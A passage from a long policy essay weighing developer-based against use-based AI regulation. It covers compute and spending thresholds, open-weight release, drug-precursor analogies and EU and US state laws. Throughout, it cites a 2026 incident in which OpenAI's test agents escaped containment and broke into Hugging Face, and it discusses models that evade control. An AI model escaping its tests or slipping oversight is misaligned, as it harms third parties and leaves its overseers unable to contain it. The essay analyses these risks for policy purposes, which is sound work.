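Safeguards also burden honest users. A request to find weaknesses in a hospital's network could come from an extortionist or from the hospital's own security staff. OpenAI has a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its models for security work, and it added Hugging Face after the attack. Vetting reduces the burden on honest users, but it gives a private company considerable power over who may defend themselves with the best tools.

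### Releases that nobody can reverse

Most of these controls stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't monitor the copies. Ansari notes that controls outside the model, such as a cloud company's checks on its customers, can still work, but people can run smaller models on their own computers.

A developer that withholds its model's weights can still publish them later, but it can't get them back if it publishes them by mistake. Rules on publishing weights therefore have to apply before publication, when only the developer can comply. Guerreiro and colleagues' revised model led to the same conclusion.

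But withholding a model achieves little if somebody else publishes a comparable one. Suppose an open-weight model would bring a 1% chance each year of a $1 trillion disaster, which is an expected loss of $10 billion a year. Banning its release saves that amount every year if nobody else would release a similar model, but only about $5 billion in total if a foreign company publishes an equally capable one six months later. The benefit of a ban therefore depends heavily on how quickly other open-weight models catch up. OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach capabilities comparable to those in the July incident soon.

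Six months may still be worth having if people use them to repair vulnerable software or protect power grids. But the ban also hinders defenders. Hugging Face's security team, for example, used open-source models to reconstruct what OpenAI's agents had done. Irreversibility is a strong reason to examine a powerful model before its developer publishes the weights, but a much weaker reason to forbid the release when people can already download an equivalent model.

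### A few companies to watch

Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies build frontier systems. If thorough oversight cost $20 million a year per company, overseeing ten would cost $200 million. That would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.02 percentage points. The same budget spread over the 18,000 organisations that were building on OpenAI's models through Microsoft in late 2023 would provide about $11,000 each, which might buy a few weeks of an inspector's time.

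These numbers also weaken Shavell's argument that negligence costs less to enforce than regulation. Checking thousands of restaurants is expensive, but checking ten developers costs little compared with the harm at stake.

Drug policy offers some evidence on what happens when a government controls a concentrated supplier. In mid-1995, American authorities shut down rogue suppliers of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions halved, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%. But the price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within eighteen months.

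Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, reviewed 26 studies of 37 controls on drug-making chemicals and judged 14 of the controls effective. Success was more common higher up the supply chain:

| Target of the control | Controls studied | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Closure of a rogue supplier | 2 | 2 |
| Wholesale trade | 10 | 5 |
| Retail sales | 25 | 7 |

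The retail rules often reached the wrong people. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014) found in *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?* that American state limits on over-the-counter medicines reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%. But according to Giommoni and colleagues, the drug's price and consumption didn't change. Imports from Mexico could replace what the small laboratories had produced. In one of the studies under review, Freylejer and Orr estimated that this substitution removed 62% to 83% of the effect the controls would otherwise have had on prices.

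The most durable success was a 2006 American rule on sodium permanganate, a chemical used to make cocaine. Cocaine's price doubled, and the number of people who had used it in the past year fell by 32%. These effects had barely faded when the studies ended, five to eight years later.

The pattern fits the argument for controlling large suppliers, but the evidence is uneven. Most of the studies concern one drug in one country, and seven have a high risk that some other event influenced the results. AI also differs from drugs because a copied model can be used indefinitely, whereas a drug maker needs fresh chemicals for every batch and runs short when a supplier is closed. Pressure on developers can therefore create scarcity only while nobody else has the weights, so preventing theft is as important as any decision about release.

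Most importantly, the effects of even the successful closure of 1995 lasted only months, because new suppliers appeared. Oversight of today's frontier developers may likewise provide only temporary protection.

### Compute thresholds

A law on developers has to define which ones it covers, or it will apply to every student who trains a small model. The usual method is a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. An American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26.

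Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, called training computation the most suitable measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve further scrutiny, because it correlates with their capabilities and risks. It is also practical. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy writers at Google DeepMind, points out that companies decide roughly how much computation to use before training starts, that regulators can audit the amount afterwards, and that it allows comparisons between companies.

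The correlation has weakened as developers have found other ways to improve models. OpenAI gave o1, released in September 2024, extra training in working through problems before answering. Epoch AI compares o1 at its strongest setting with GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. The score rose from 48% to 77% on difficult science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the computation used in the original training. Using the same amount of computation for more of the original training would have barely improved the model.

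A developer can also train a small model to imitate a large one, a method called distillation. Regulators typically count only the computation used to train the small model, although much of its ability comes from the computation used to train the large one.

The hardest problem for a threshold is computation used after training, when people run the model. A model can reason for longer, attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer, or divide the work among hundreds of copies. Ansari gives the example of a capability that would need 10^26 training calculations if the model answered in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it had enough computation while running. A model trained with 10^24 calculations is at a tenth of the EU's threshold.

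Such thresholds can also cover too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the EU's figure dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the European Commission had not committed to one. As chips improve, more ordinary models will exceed a fixed threshold.

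Legislators then have to decide which computation counts. They have to decide, for example, whether to include the computation wasted when a training run fails halfway and the company restarts it, and the computation that a second model used to write the training text. The EU includes computation used to write training text, whereas the American order didn't. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that American states would answer such questions differently, so that the same model would be covered in one state but not in another.

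A compute threshold is still useful as a first filter for the largest models, which is all Heim and Koessler proposed it for. OpenAI described its internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a threshold would very probably have covered it. But agents using an extraordinary amount of reasoning drove the July incident, and a regulator who knew only the size of the training run would have had no warning of that. It would therefore be a serious mistake to treat a model below the threshold as safe.

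### Capability tests

A law could instead cover any model with a dangerous capability, such as being able to help a novice make a pathogen. This targets the danger itself, and it catches a small model that distillation or extra reasoning has made dangerous. But a rule about training comes too late if people discover the capability only after training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) supports compute thresholds as a stand-in because people often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained or even deployed it.

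Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such a trigger gives companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring them under regulation. The public currently depends on developers for much of what it knows about these abilities, so that incentive could do real damage.

Extra computation also complicates tests. A result applies to a model with a certain amount of reasoning, certain tools and a certain number of copies. If a tester allows the model an hour per problem, the result is weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve by letting it run for a month. Epoch AI shows that access to tools can substantially raise a model's scores without further training. A regulator would have to specify generous test conditions and repeat the tests as better tools appeared.

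Capability tests are therefore a poor way to decide which developers to regulate in the first place, but a good way to decide which regulated developers need stricter safeguards. If the law already requires certain developers to test, they can't avoid the rules by not testing.

### The company as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan disagree about the value of lawsuits, but they agree that frontier regulation should apply to companies rather than to particular models or uses. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and a legislature could count only spending on computation.

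American regulators approve each drug individually because a drug stays much the same after approval. Bank regulators supervise the bank as a whole, since its products can become dangerous overnight if it changes how it operates. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier developer is more like a bank, because it constantly updates its models, combines them and uses some of them to build others.

Supervising the company also covers dangers that aren't tied to any one model. An employee might sabotage the safety systems, or a foreign government might steal a training method. A powerful agent that lacks information about pathogens might work alongside a weaker model that has it. Nobody has to decide when a modified model becomes a new one, because the company could report at regular intervals on the dangerous abilities it has found in any of its systems, and report separately before a decision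 that greatly raises the risk.

Such a rule would have applied to OpenAI from the first signs of trouble in May 2026, whichever model was responsible. If it had required the company to investigate and report containment failures, the people who restarted the tests in July might have learned what one team had observed. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave the rule's requirements open, with options that range from disclosure to inspections as intensive as those at nuclear plants.

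A company could try to evade a spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. But courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one, and the split would be easy to spot with so few companies at the frontier. A more serious gap is that the threshold would miss dangerous models that cost little to build, such as one that a start-up distils from a frontier model for $20 million. Efficiency gains undermine spending thresholds as well as compute thresholds, at least for newcomers. They matter less for the leading developers, which tend to spend their savings on something more ambitious.

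The table compares how the three triggers would handle different cases.

| Case | Compute threshold | Capability test | Company spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading developer uses a very large model only internally | Covered | Covered once somebody tests it | Covered |
| The same developer distils a small model and lets it reason for days | Usually missed | Covered if the test allows as much reasoning | Covered |
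| Hundreds of its small models work as a team | Usually missed | Covered if the test includes the team | Covered |
| Its staff handle a secret training method carelessly | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| A start-up cheaply builds a model that can help make pathogens | Missed | Covered if the start-up tests it | Missed |
| A mid-sized company trains an ordinary model on cheaper, faster chips | Covered needlessly | Left out | Left out |

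Computation spent after training weakens the company-wide trigger least, because that trigger counts a developer's spending on both training and running models. A legislature could cover any developer that passes either the spending threshold or the compute threshold, require it to test its systems under generous conditions, and then set stricter duties based on the results.

The start-up in the table would still escape the rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. A second set of company-wide rules might work if only a manageable number of firms could build such models. If thousands could, governments might consider strict controls on who may possess or use them, but these controls would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about investing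 heavily in infrastructure that can withstand an attack.

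## The case for regulating uses and sectors

Controls on developers work best if a developer can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, and if people can't get the same abilities elsewhere. Supporters of *use-based regulation* doubt that either condition holds. They would put most legal duties on the organisations and people who apply AI, and would rely mainly on the authorities that already oversee medicine, banking and other sectors.

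### One medical answer in three settings

Suppose someone asks a model how much of a common heart drug is dangerous and what an overdose looks like. The person could be a doctor trying to save a patient, a novelist writing a murder scene, or someone planning to poison a person. The model could give all three the same accurate answer. It can't reliably tell them apart, because the poisoner can claim to be a doctor.

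| Setting | What decides whether the answer does harm | Who can prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | The doctor's skill and the patient's condition | The hospital and medical regulators |
| Novel | Nothing, since the death is fictional | Nobody needs to |
| Crime | The poisoner's intention and access to the drug | Pharmacies and the police |

The best-known version of this argument is *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It uses the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The danger is in the linked page, which the model has no access to, so the only way for a model to refuse every request for a phishing email is to refuse to write emails at all. Similarly, a propagandist could ask a model for accurate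 news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards.

A deployer can often supply the context the model lacks. If only clinical staff can log in to a hospital's system, the hospital can let it discuss overdoses freely. A company that sells a homework app for children can block that topic.

This argument shows that a model will sometimes misjudge requests, but it doesn't show that the model should answer all of them. Suppose a million people ask about the heart drug, and ten of them are poisoners. Any pharmacology textbook has the same facts, so the answer might raise each poisoner's chance of success by only one percentage point, which adds 0.1 expected deaths. If the answers save even one patient, the model should give them.

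Now suppose a million people ask for help with growing a dangerous virus. Ten mean harm, and the help gives each of those ten a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a pandemic that kills a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths. Refusing everyone may be right, even though almost all had good reasons to ask. The model has no more information about these people's intentions than it had about the others', but a mistake could do far more harm.

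Narayanan and Kapoor accept some trade-offs of this kind. They want models to refuse requests for child sexual abuse material in every context, and they think it worthwhile for a developer to block all nude images to stop fake ones of real people. Cullen (2024) replied to them directly in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, arguing that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that blanket statements don't help anyone choose between them.

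The essay's discussion of biological weapons has held up less well. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the relevant information was already online and that the laboratory work was the hard part, but OpenAI has since found that one of its models can help novices. The essay also deals mainly with misuse, and they say their argument applies less strongly to accidents, so it has little bearing on agents that escape from a developer's own tests.

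### Conduct and tools

Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, also argues from history. American lawmakers put no special duties on the developers of TCP/IP, the rules computers use to exchange data over the internet. They punished people who used the internet to break the law. Likewise, a person who attacks someone with a hammer commits a crime, but no special law dictates how companies make hammers. Laws against fraud and discrimination have no exception for AI, so Perault would fund their enforcement, for example by training prosecutors.

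Perault works for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and would benefit from lighter rules on developers. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Older disputes give some support to regulating uses. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, describes a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995. The first draft would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that Congress passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime, so it did not cover a novelist who wrote about making a bomb. The American government also tried to restrict encryption because criminals might use it. Courts and later administrations undid those limits, and encryption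 now protects online banking and shopping.

Governments regulate how companies make some tools. Cars have to meet design standards, and new medicines need approval before sale, partly because drivers can't inspect their brakes and patients can't test their pills. A hospital that can't see inside an AI model is in a similar position. AI agents also choose their own next steps, unlike simple tools such as hammers.

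Howell (2024), in *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*, warns that a developer held liable for everything other people did with its model would never release the weights. Similarly, if carmakers had to prevent every misuse of a car, including its use by a suicide bomber, they could sell cars only under tight control. This is a strong objection to unlimited liability for developers, but a much weaker one to requiring reasonable precautions against dangers they have already found.

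Rules about technology can also push companies towards substitutes that are no safer. Wang and colleagues cite European rules on genetically modified crops, which targeted plants altered with one technique. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may pose equal or greater risks. A rule about the safety of the crop would have covered both methods.

### What sector regulators add

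A regulator that oversees one use of AI can test how well a system does a specific task. It can test the hospital's diagnostic system on scans from patients whose diagnoses doctors later confirmed, and another team can repeat the test. Wang and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model has no such defined task. Evaluators instead test broad abilities such as reasoning, and the results may be a poor guide to how the model will perform in a clinic. Wang and colleagues therefore expect rules on the model itself to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

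Specialists also know what to look for. A bank supervisor understands how a lender might discriminate without mentioning race, and a biosecurity official understands how people obtain dangerous materials. Wang and colleagues note that such fields have their own legal tests and attitudes to risk. A single AI agency would have to rebuild all this expertise or borrow it.

Sector regulators often have the necessary powers already. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* cites HIPAA, a 1996 American health privacy law that still governs how hospitals' AI tools handle patient records. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* praises the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, for banning fake reviews without targeting the developers of the models that write them. A model would struggle to tell a customer who wants help with an honest review from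 a spammer.

A sector regulator can also set requirements in proportion to the harm a system might do. Suppose a safety assessment costs $20,000 and halves the expected harm from an AI system. The assessment is worth its cost only if the expected harm without it is more than $40,000. A hospital whose system has an expected harm of $1 million should carry out the assessment, while a florist whose chatbot has an expected harm of $500 should not. The same model may power both systems, so a rule based only on the model would impose the same requirement on both.

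An essay in Fortune (2026) argues that tests before release can't cover every task, tool and setting, since some of the tools don't exist yet. It recommends continuous checks on AI in use, and compares this to how society regulates driving and medicine. The comparison supports checks at both stages, because drivers and doctors have to pass a test before they start.

Regulating use also covers AI developed abroad. A hospital has to obey its own country's medical law whether its model comes from California or Beijing. A national regulator may have no power over a foreign developer, but it can still forbid the hospital to use an unsafe system.

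### How long a capability stays contained

In a 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that governments can keep dangerous capabilities away from the public for long. Controls on nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium being hard to make. AI has no equally scarce ingredient, and many people know the basic techniques. To stop a capability from spreading, a government would need to control open-weight releases and even ordinary access to closed models. Each new advance might then bring demands for further control.

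The argument depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by comparing an open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well on a general index. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, came out on November 4, 2026, and its score matched that of a closed model released 64 days earlier. By December 3 no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

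In cybersecurity the lag is longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. The best open-weight model was about four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and nearly seven on the networks. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, later reached a similar result with a different index.

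| What the researchers measured | When | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open-weight model (Raschka) | December 2026 | 93 days |
| General ability, best American open-weight model (Raschka) | December 2026 | 177 days |
| Cybersecurity (Lee and Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |

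The measured lag of open models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of about four to six months when the questions are public, but eight to ten months when they are private. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make their models look better than they are. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released, which would make the true lag longer.

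These figures show that a purely national rule would do little to curb misuse of open-weight models. If the United States had banned American companies from releasing weights, the best open-weight model on Raschka's index would still have been Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months ahead of its best American rival. According to *The state of open source AI* (2026) by Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, the American government considered banning them during the summer and decided against it.

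Foreign developers also have commercial reasons to publish their models' weights. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) describes how Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, stopped taking new subscribers three days after announcing an earlier model because it ran out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines, so it can spread much further.

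Built-in safeguards offer limited protection after such a release, because people with the weights can often remove them. Some models have few to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation in which a leading Chinese open-weight model refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or sensitive biology tasks testers set.

Cloud companies' checks on their customers also become less effective over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within about a year.

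These arguments don't weaken the case for rules on how developers contain their own agents. When the most capable systems are also the most dangerous, the risk appears first at the companies developing them, and rules for those companies can reduce it even if others catch up three months later.

### What a few months are worth

Even a short lag may be valuable if defenders use it. AISI treats the lag as time for people with access to the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that temporary limits on access could help in this way.

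How much they help depends on the speed of repairs. Suppose defenders repair a constant share of the remaining weaknesses each month, so that the average repair takes T months. After a lag of L months, the share still open to attack is

e^(−L/T).

With a six-month lag, 14% of the weaknesses remain when attackers catch up if repairs take three months on average, and 61% remain if they take a year. The lag therefore helps a software company with its own security team much more than it helps a rural hospital that updates its computers once a year.

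To find out whether the lag helps, researchers would need to measure how quickly organisations repair the flaws that closed models find. They could also compare organisations that had early access to those models with similar ones that didn't. If the lag helps, those with early access should suffer fewer successful attacks once open-weight models catch up. The comparison would be misleading if developers gave early access mainly to organisations that were already well protected.

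Nobody has published such a study, and the events of 2026 are hard to interpret. In April, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cybersecurity capability that AISI had seen. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026) concluded in a Lawfare newsletter that progress in open-weight models had made the debate about limiting access to Anthropic's Mythos moot.

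*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that people named "Black October". Emergency security teams were under strain, and Lambert's best guess was that more people and money were going into repairs. The disclosures may mean that defenders were finding flaws in time, or that they had too little time to fix them. Records of attacks and repairs could show which is true, but the number of disclosures can't.

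### The cost of preventive rules on users

Rules on uses can be expensive too. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes punishing harmful uses after they happen, which Ball supports, from requiring deployers to complete assessments beforehand. Ball was OpenAI's head of strategic futures by July 2026, according to Krywko, but the paper came earlier.

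Ball's examples of preventive rules include Colorado's 2024 AI law and the impact assessments in the EU's AI Act. Such rules can impose paperwork on firms throughout the economy, many of which already have a reason to be careful because people can sue them. Ball also thinks the paperwork does not address the difficult question of what responsible use looks like in a particular field. Regulators would do better to set measurable standards, such as a maximum rate of missed tumours.

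Total compliance costs can be large even when each firm pays little. If 100,000 deployers each spent $20,000 a year on assessments, they would spend $2 billion, ten times the cost of overseeing ten frontier developers at $20 million each. The comparison shows why preventive rules on uses should cover only high-stakes uses, though it doesn't show which policy is better, since the two would prevent different harms.

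This also weakens Perault's argument that start-ups can't afford the lawyers and engineers needed to comply with rules on model development. A compute or spending threshold can exempt small developers, whereas a broad rule on uses would apply to small shops and clinics that never trained a model. A start-up that sells software to hospitals might prefer a rule on the developer of its underlying model to having to complete a long assessment itself.

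Punishing harmful uses afterwards avoids the paperwork, but it leaves the police to investigate crimes that a developer might have prevented. Ball imagines AI agents committing 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If each took ten hours to investigate, that day's frauds would require 100,000 hours of work, or a full working day for 12,500 investigators. A developer that noticed the pattern could close the accounts. Ball considers it unjust to put the whole burden on law enforcement and taxpayers.

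The two sides largely agree on monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor favour it because an account's hundreds of requests reveal much more about its owner's purpose than a single request does. They would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

Legislators can also use a rule on use to regulate development without admitting it. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?* gives the example of a fraud law that makes developers fully liable for their customers' crimes. The law looks like a rule about conduct, but developers would have to redesign their models to comply. A legislature that wants to leave development alone therefore has to check who would be liable under its rules on use.

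### Gaps between sectors and users outside the law

Sector rules also have gaps. HIPAA applies to hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but usually not to what a person tells a general-purpose chatbot about an illness. A company may call its product a wellness coach to avoid the rules for medical devices. A personal agent might book a flight, move money between accounts and suggest a change of medication. Three regulators would each be responsible for part of what it did, but no regulator would be responsible for the agent as a whole.

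A government can close some of these gaps with general consumer protection law, or by giving one authority the job of spotting faults that appear in several sectors. The more it does this, the closer it comes to having a general AI regulator. The government would also need information from developers, since such faults probably come from a shared model. Another weakness of regulating only downstream firms is that, in Laufer and colleagues' model, weak rules can lead the developer to do less on safety.

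The most serious gap concerns harms with no lawful deployer, such as those from terrorists or escaped agents. Wang and colleagues, whose paper makes one of the most detailed arguments for regulating uses, accept an exception for such cases. They would allow rules on the technology itself if three conditions hold:

- Rules on uses demonstrably can't deal with the risk in practice.
- The risk is severe and plausible, and it comes from the technology itself.
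- The benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

Wang and colleagues mention engineered pandemics and loss of control over advanced AI as catastrophic risks that may justify such rules. The July 2026 break-in meets the first condition, because no rule on customers could have prevented it. It also gives good evidence for the second, although the damage was limited. A requirement to isolate agents during tests would probably meet the third, since its burden would be small compared with the harm a worse escape might do. A permanent ban on open-weight models would have much more difficulty meeting the third, because it would take a useful tool from many people while foreign versions remained available.

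### Defence at the point of harm

Governments can also act at a third point, the physical target or computer where an attack has to succeed. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that email scanners and lists of dangerous websites are the best defences against phishing, whether a person or a model wrote the message. Their longer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, recommends resilience (the ability to withstand and recover from harm) as the main approach to catastrophic risks.

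For biological weapons, Wang and colleagues describe a *risk chain* from a harmful intention to an idea, a genetic sequence, a living organism, and its release. Companies that make DNA to order can interrupt the chain by screening orders. Screening works against attackers who use an open-weight model, a closed model, or no AI at all. Even if a model's safeguards had failed, screening that stopped 90% of the attackers who reached this stage would cut the risk to a tenth.

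But screening has some of the same weaknesses as controls on developers. An attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, perhaps abroad. Wang and colleagues also warn that AI could help people avoid controls on known dangerous materials. They expect physical obstacles to remain effective better than rules that depend on keeping knowledge scarce, and advise regulators to check regularly which obstacles still work.

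Kapoor and Narayanan point out that for years automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and that anyone could download many of these tools. Defenders gained the most because they could run the tools on their own systems with full access. The early internet was much less reassuring, because for a while a 15-year-old could knock major shopping sites and search engines offline.

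Security fixes can also help attackers. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found that an open-weight model could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Software makers therefore need to find flaws faster and install fixes on users' computers sooner after publishing them.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments are bad at resilience. Resilience needs money, new laws and cooperation among many agencies, while a restriction on a few companies may need only an order from the president. They think governments should get better at it anyway, because a single technical advance could defeat a policy that relied only on restricting access. That advice may be right for the long run, but it doesn't protect a school or power grid that hasn't yet received help.

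If hospitals and taxpayers pay for all the defences, developers have too little reason to hold back dangerous capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that developers should, morally, bear some of the cost of harmful uses, but that there is no legal tool to make them do so. A fee on developers could fund screening and repairs without anyone having to predict which customer would cause harm.

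### Harms that suit rules on uses

Rules on how AI is used work best when a law-abiding organisation controls the setting, the harm depends on that setting, and somebody can correct a mistake before it becomes a disaster. Missed tumours, biased loan decisions, unfair tenant screening and careless handling of patient records all meet these conditions. In each case, a regulator can identify the responsible organisation, measure its results and order it to stop.

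Rules on uses work less well for fraud, because the police need help from whoever hosts the model and can see the pattern. They are least effective against engineered pandemics and escaped agents. Those risks require safeguards at the developer, where safeguards can still work, and defences such as DNA screening that don't depend on which model an attacker has.

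## How current laws divide duties between developers and users

The European Union has rules for both developers and deployers, and they cover preventing harm and compensating people for it. American states have mostly required the largest developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, and Congress has passed no general law on AI safety or liability. As of early December 2026, several of the most important rules had yet to take effect.

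### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has one set of duties for models and another for uses. A developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, give firms that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses systemic risk, which the act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations, the developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

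These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that about three weeks after gaining the power to enforce them, the Commission asked developers how they were complying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were reportedly among those asked.

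The act is poorly suited to the break-in at Hugging Face because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal test. The Commission is looking into the incident. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, says the act is enough to deal with autonomous agents, while scientific advisers want stronger oversight of models that companies develop for internal use.

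In regulating uses, the act defines a system as *high-risk* if it serves a listed purpose, such as hiring or credit scoring, or forms part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The medical software firm would have to manage the diagnostic system's risks, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. The hospital would have to follow the firm's instructions, assign trained staff to supervise the system, monitor its results and keep its logs. Breaching these duties carries the same maximum fine as breaching the rules for models.

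These high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the act, postponed them. The trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in products. The EU can therefore fine the developer of a general-purpose model today but cannot yet enforce the act's main rules on a hospital or a bank, which is the opposite of the order supporters of use-based regulation would have chosen.

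The amendments also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans began on December 2, 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Selling or using such a system is illegal, so the bans apply to both developers and deployers.

Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model takes on the duties for such models only if its changes use more than about a third of the computation that went into the original. Very few firms will reach that threshold, since a modification usually uses less than 1% as much computation as the original training. The rules on uses will apply to many more of these firms. For example, a hospital that turned an ordinary chatbot into a diagnostic tool could take on all the duties of a high-risk system's maker.

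### Compensation in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, while American courts have not settled whether software counts as one. People can claim for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. They must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

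A patient whose tumour the system missed could sue the medical software firm. The patient could probably also sue the developer, if its model was a defective component of the firm's product. Each would be liable for the full compensation, and neither could use a contract to avoid paying the patient, though they could agree how to divide the cost between themselves. The hospital only used the product, so a claim against it would depend on national negligence law.

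The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It will presume a defect if the company refuses or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. Regulation and liability therefore reinforce each other, as in Shavell's case for using both. But because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules, a patient injured in 2027 would have to rely on a breach of another safety law, such as the one for medical devices.

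The directive has two large gaps. A company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a country has removed this defence. With new kinds of AI failure, the defence may rule out claims in the cases where strict liability would matter most. The directive also does not cover claims by businesses, purely financial losses or discrimination, so neither Hugging Face nor a borrower turned down by a biased system could use it.

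A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped some of these victims. In claims for careless conduct, it would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. Uuk names Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss among the members of the European Parliament who see gaps in the law after the recent incidents. They worry that the public and European businesses are not fully protected when a large developer's experiment goes wrong.

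### Frontier developers in three American states

California's legislature first tried to set a standard of care. SB 1047, which it passed in 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that smaller models might be just as dangerous and that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting.

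SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires disclosure instead. New York and Illinois copied its main features. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), each law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws also define catastrophic risk almost identically. The engrossed bill for the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed law, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model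 that evades control.

A large developer must publish a framework for managing these risks, follow it, and report on each new model. The duties extend to internal use. Under the Illinois bill, a large developer must regularly send the state's emergency agency summaries of the risks from models that only its own staff use.

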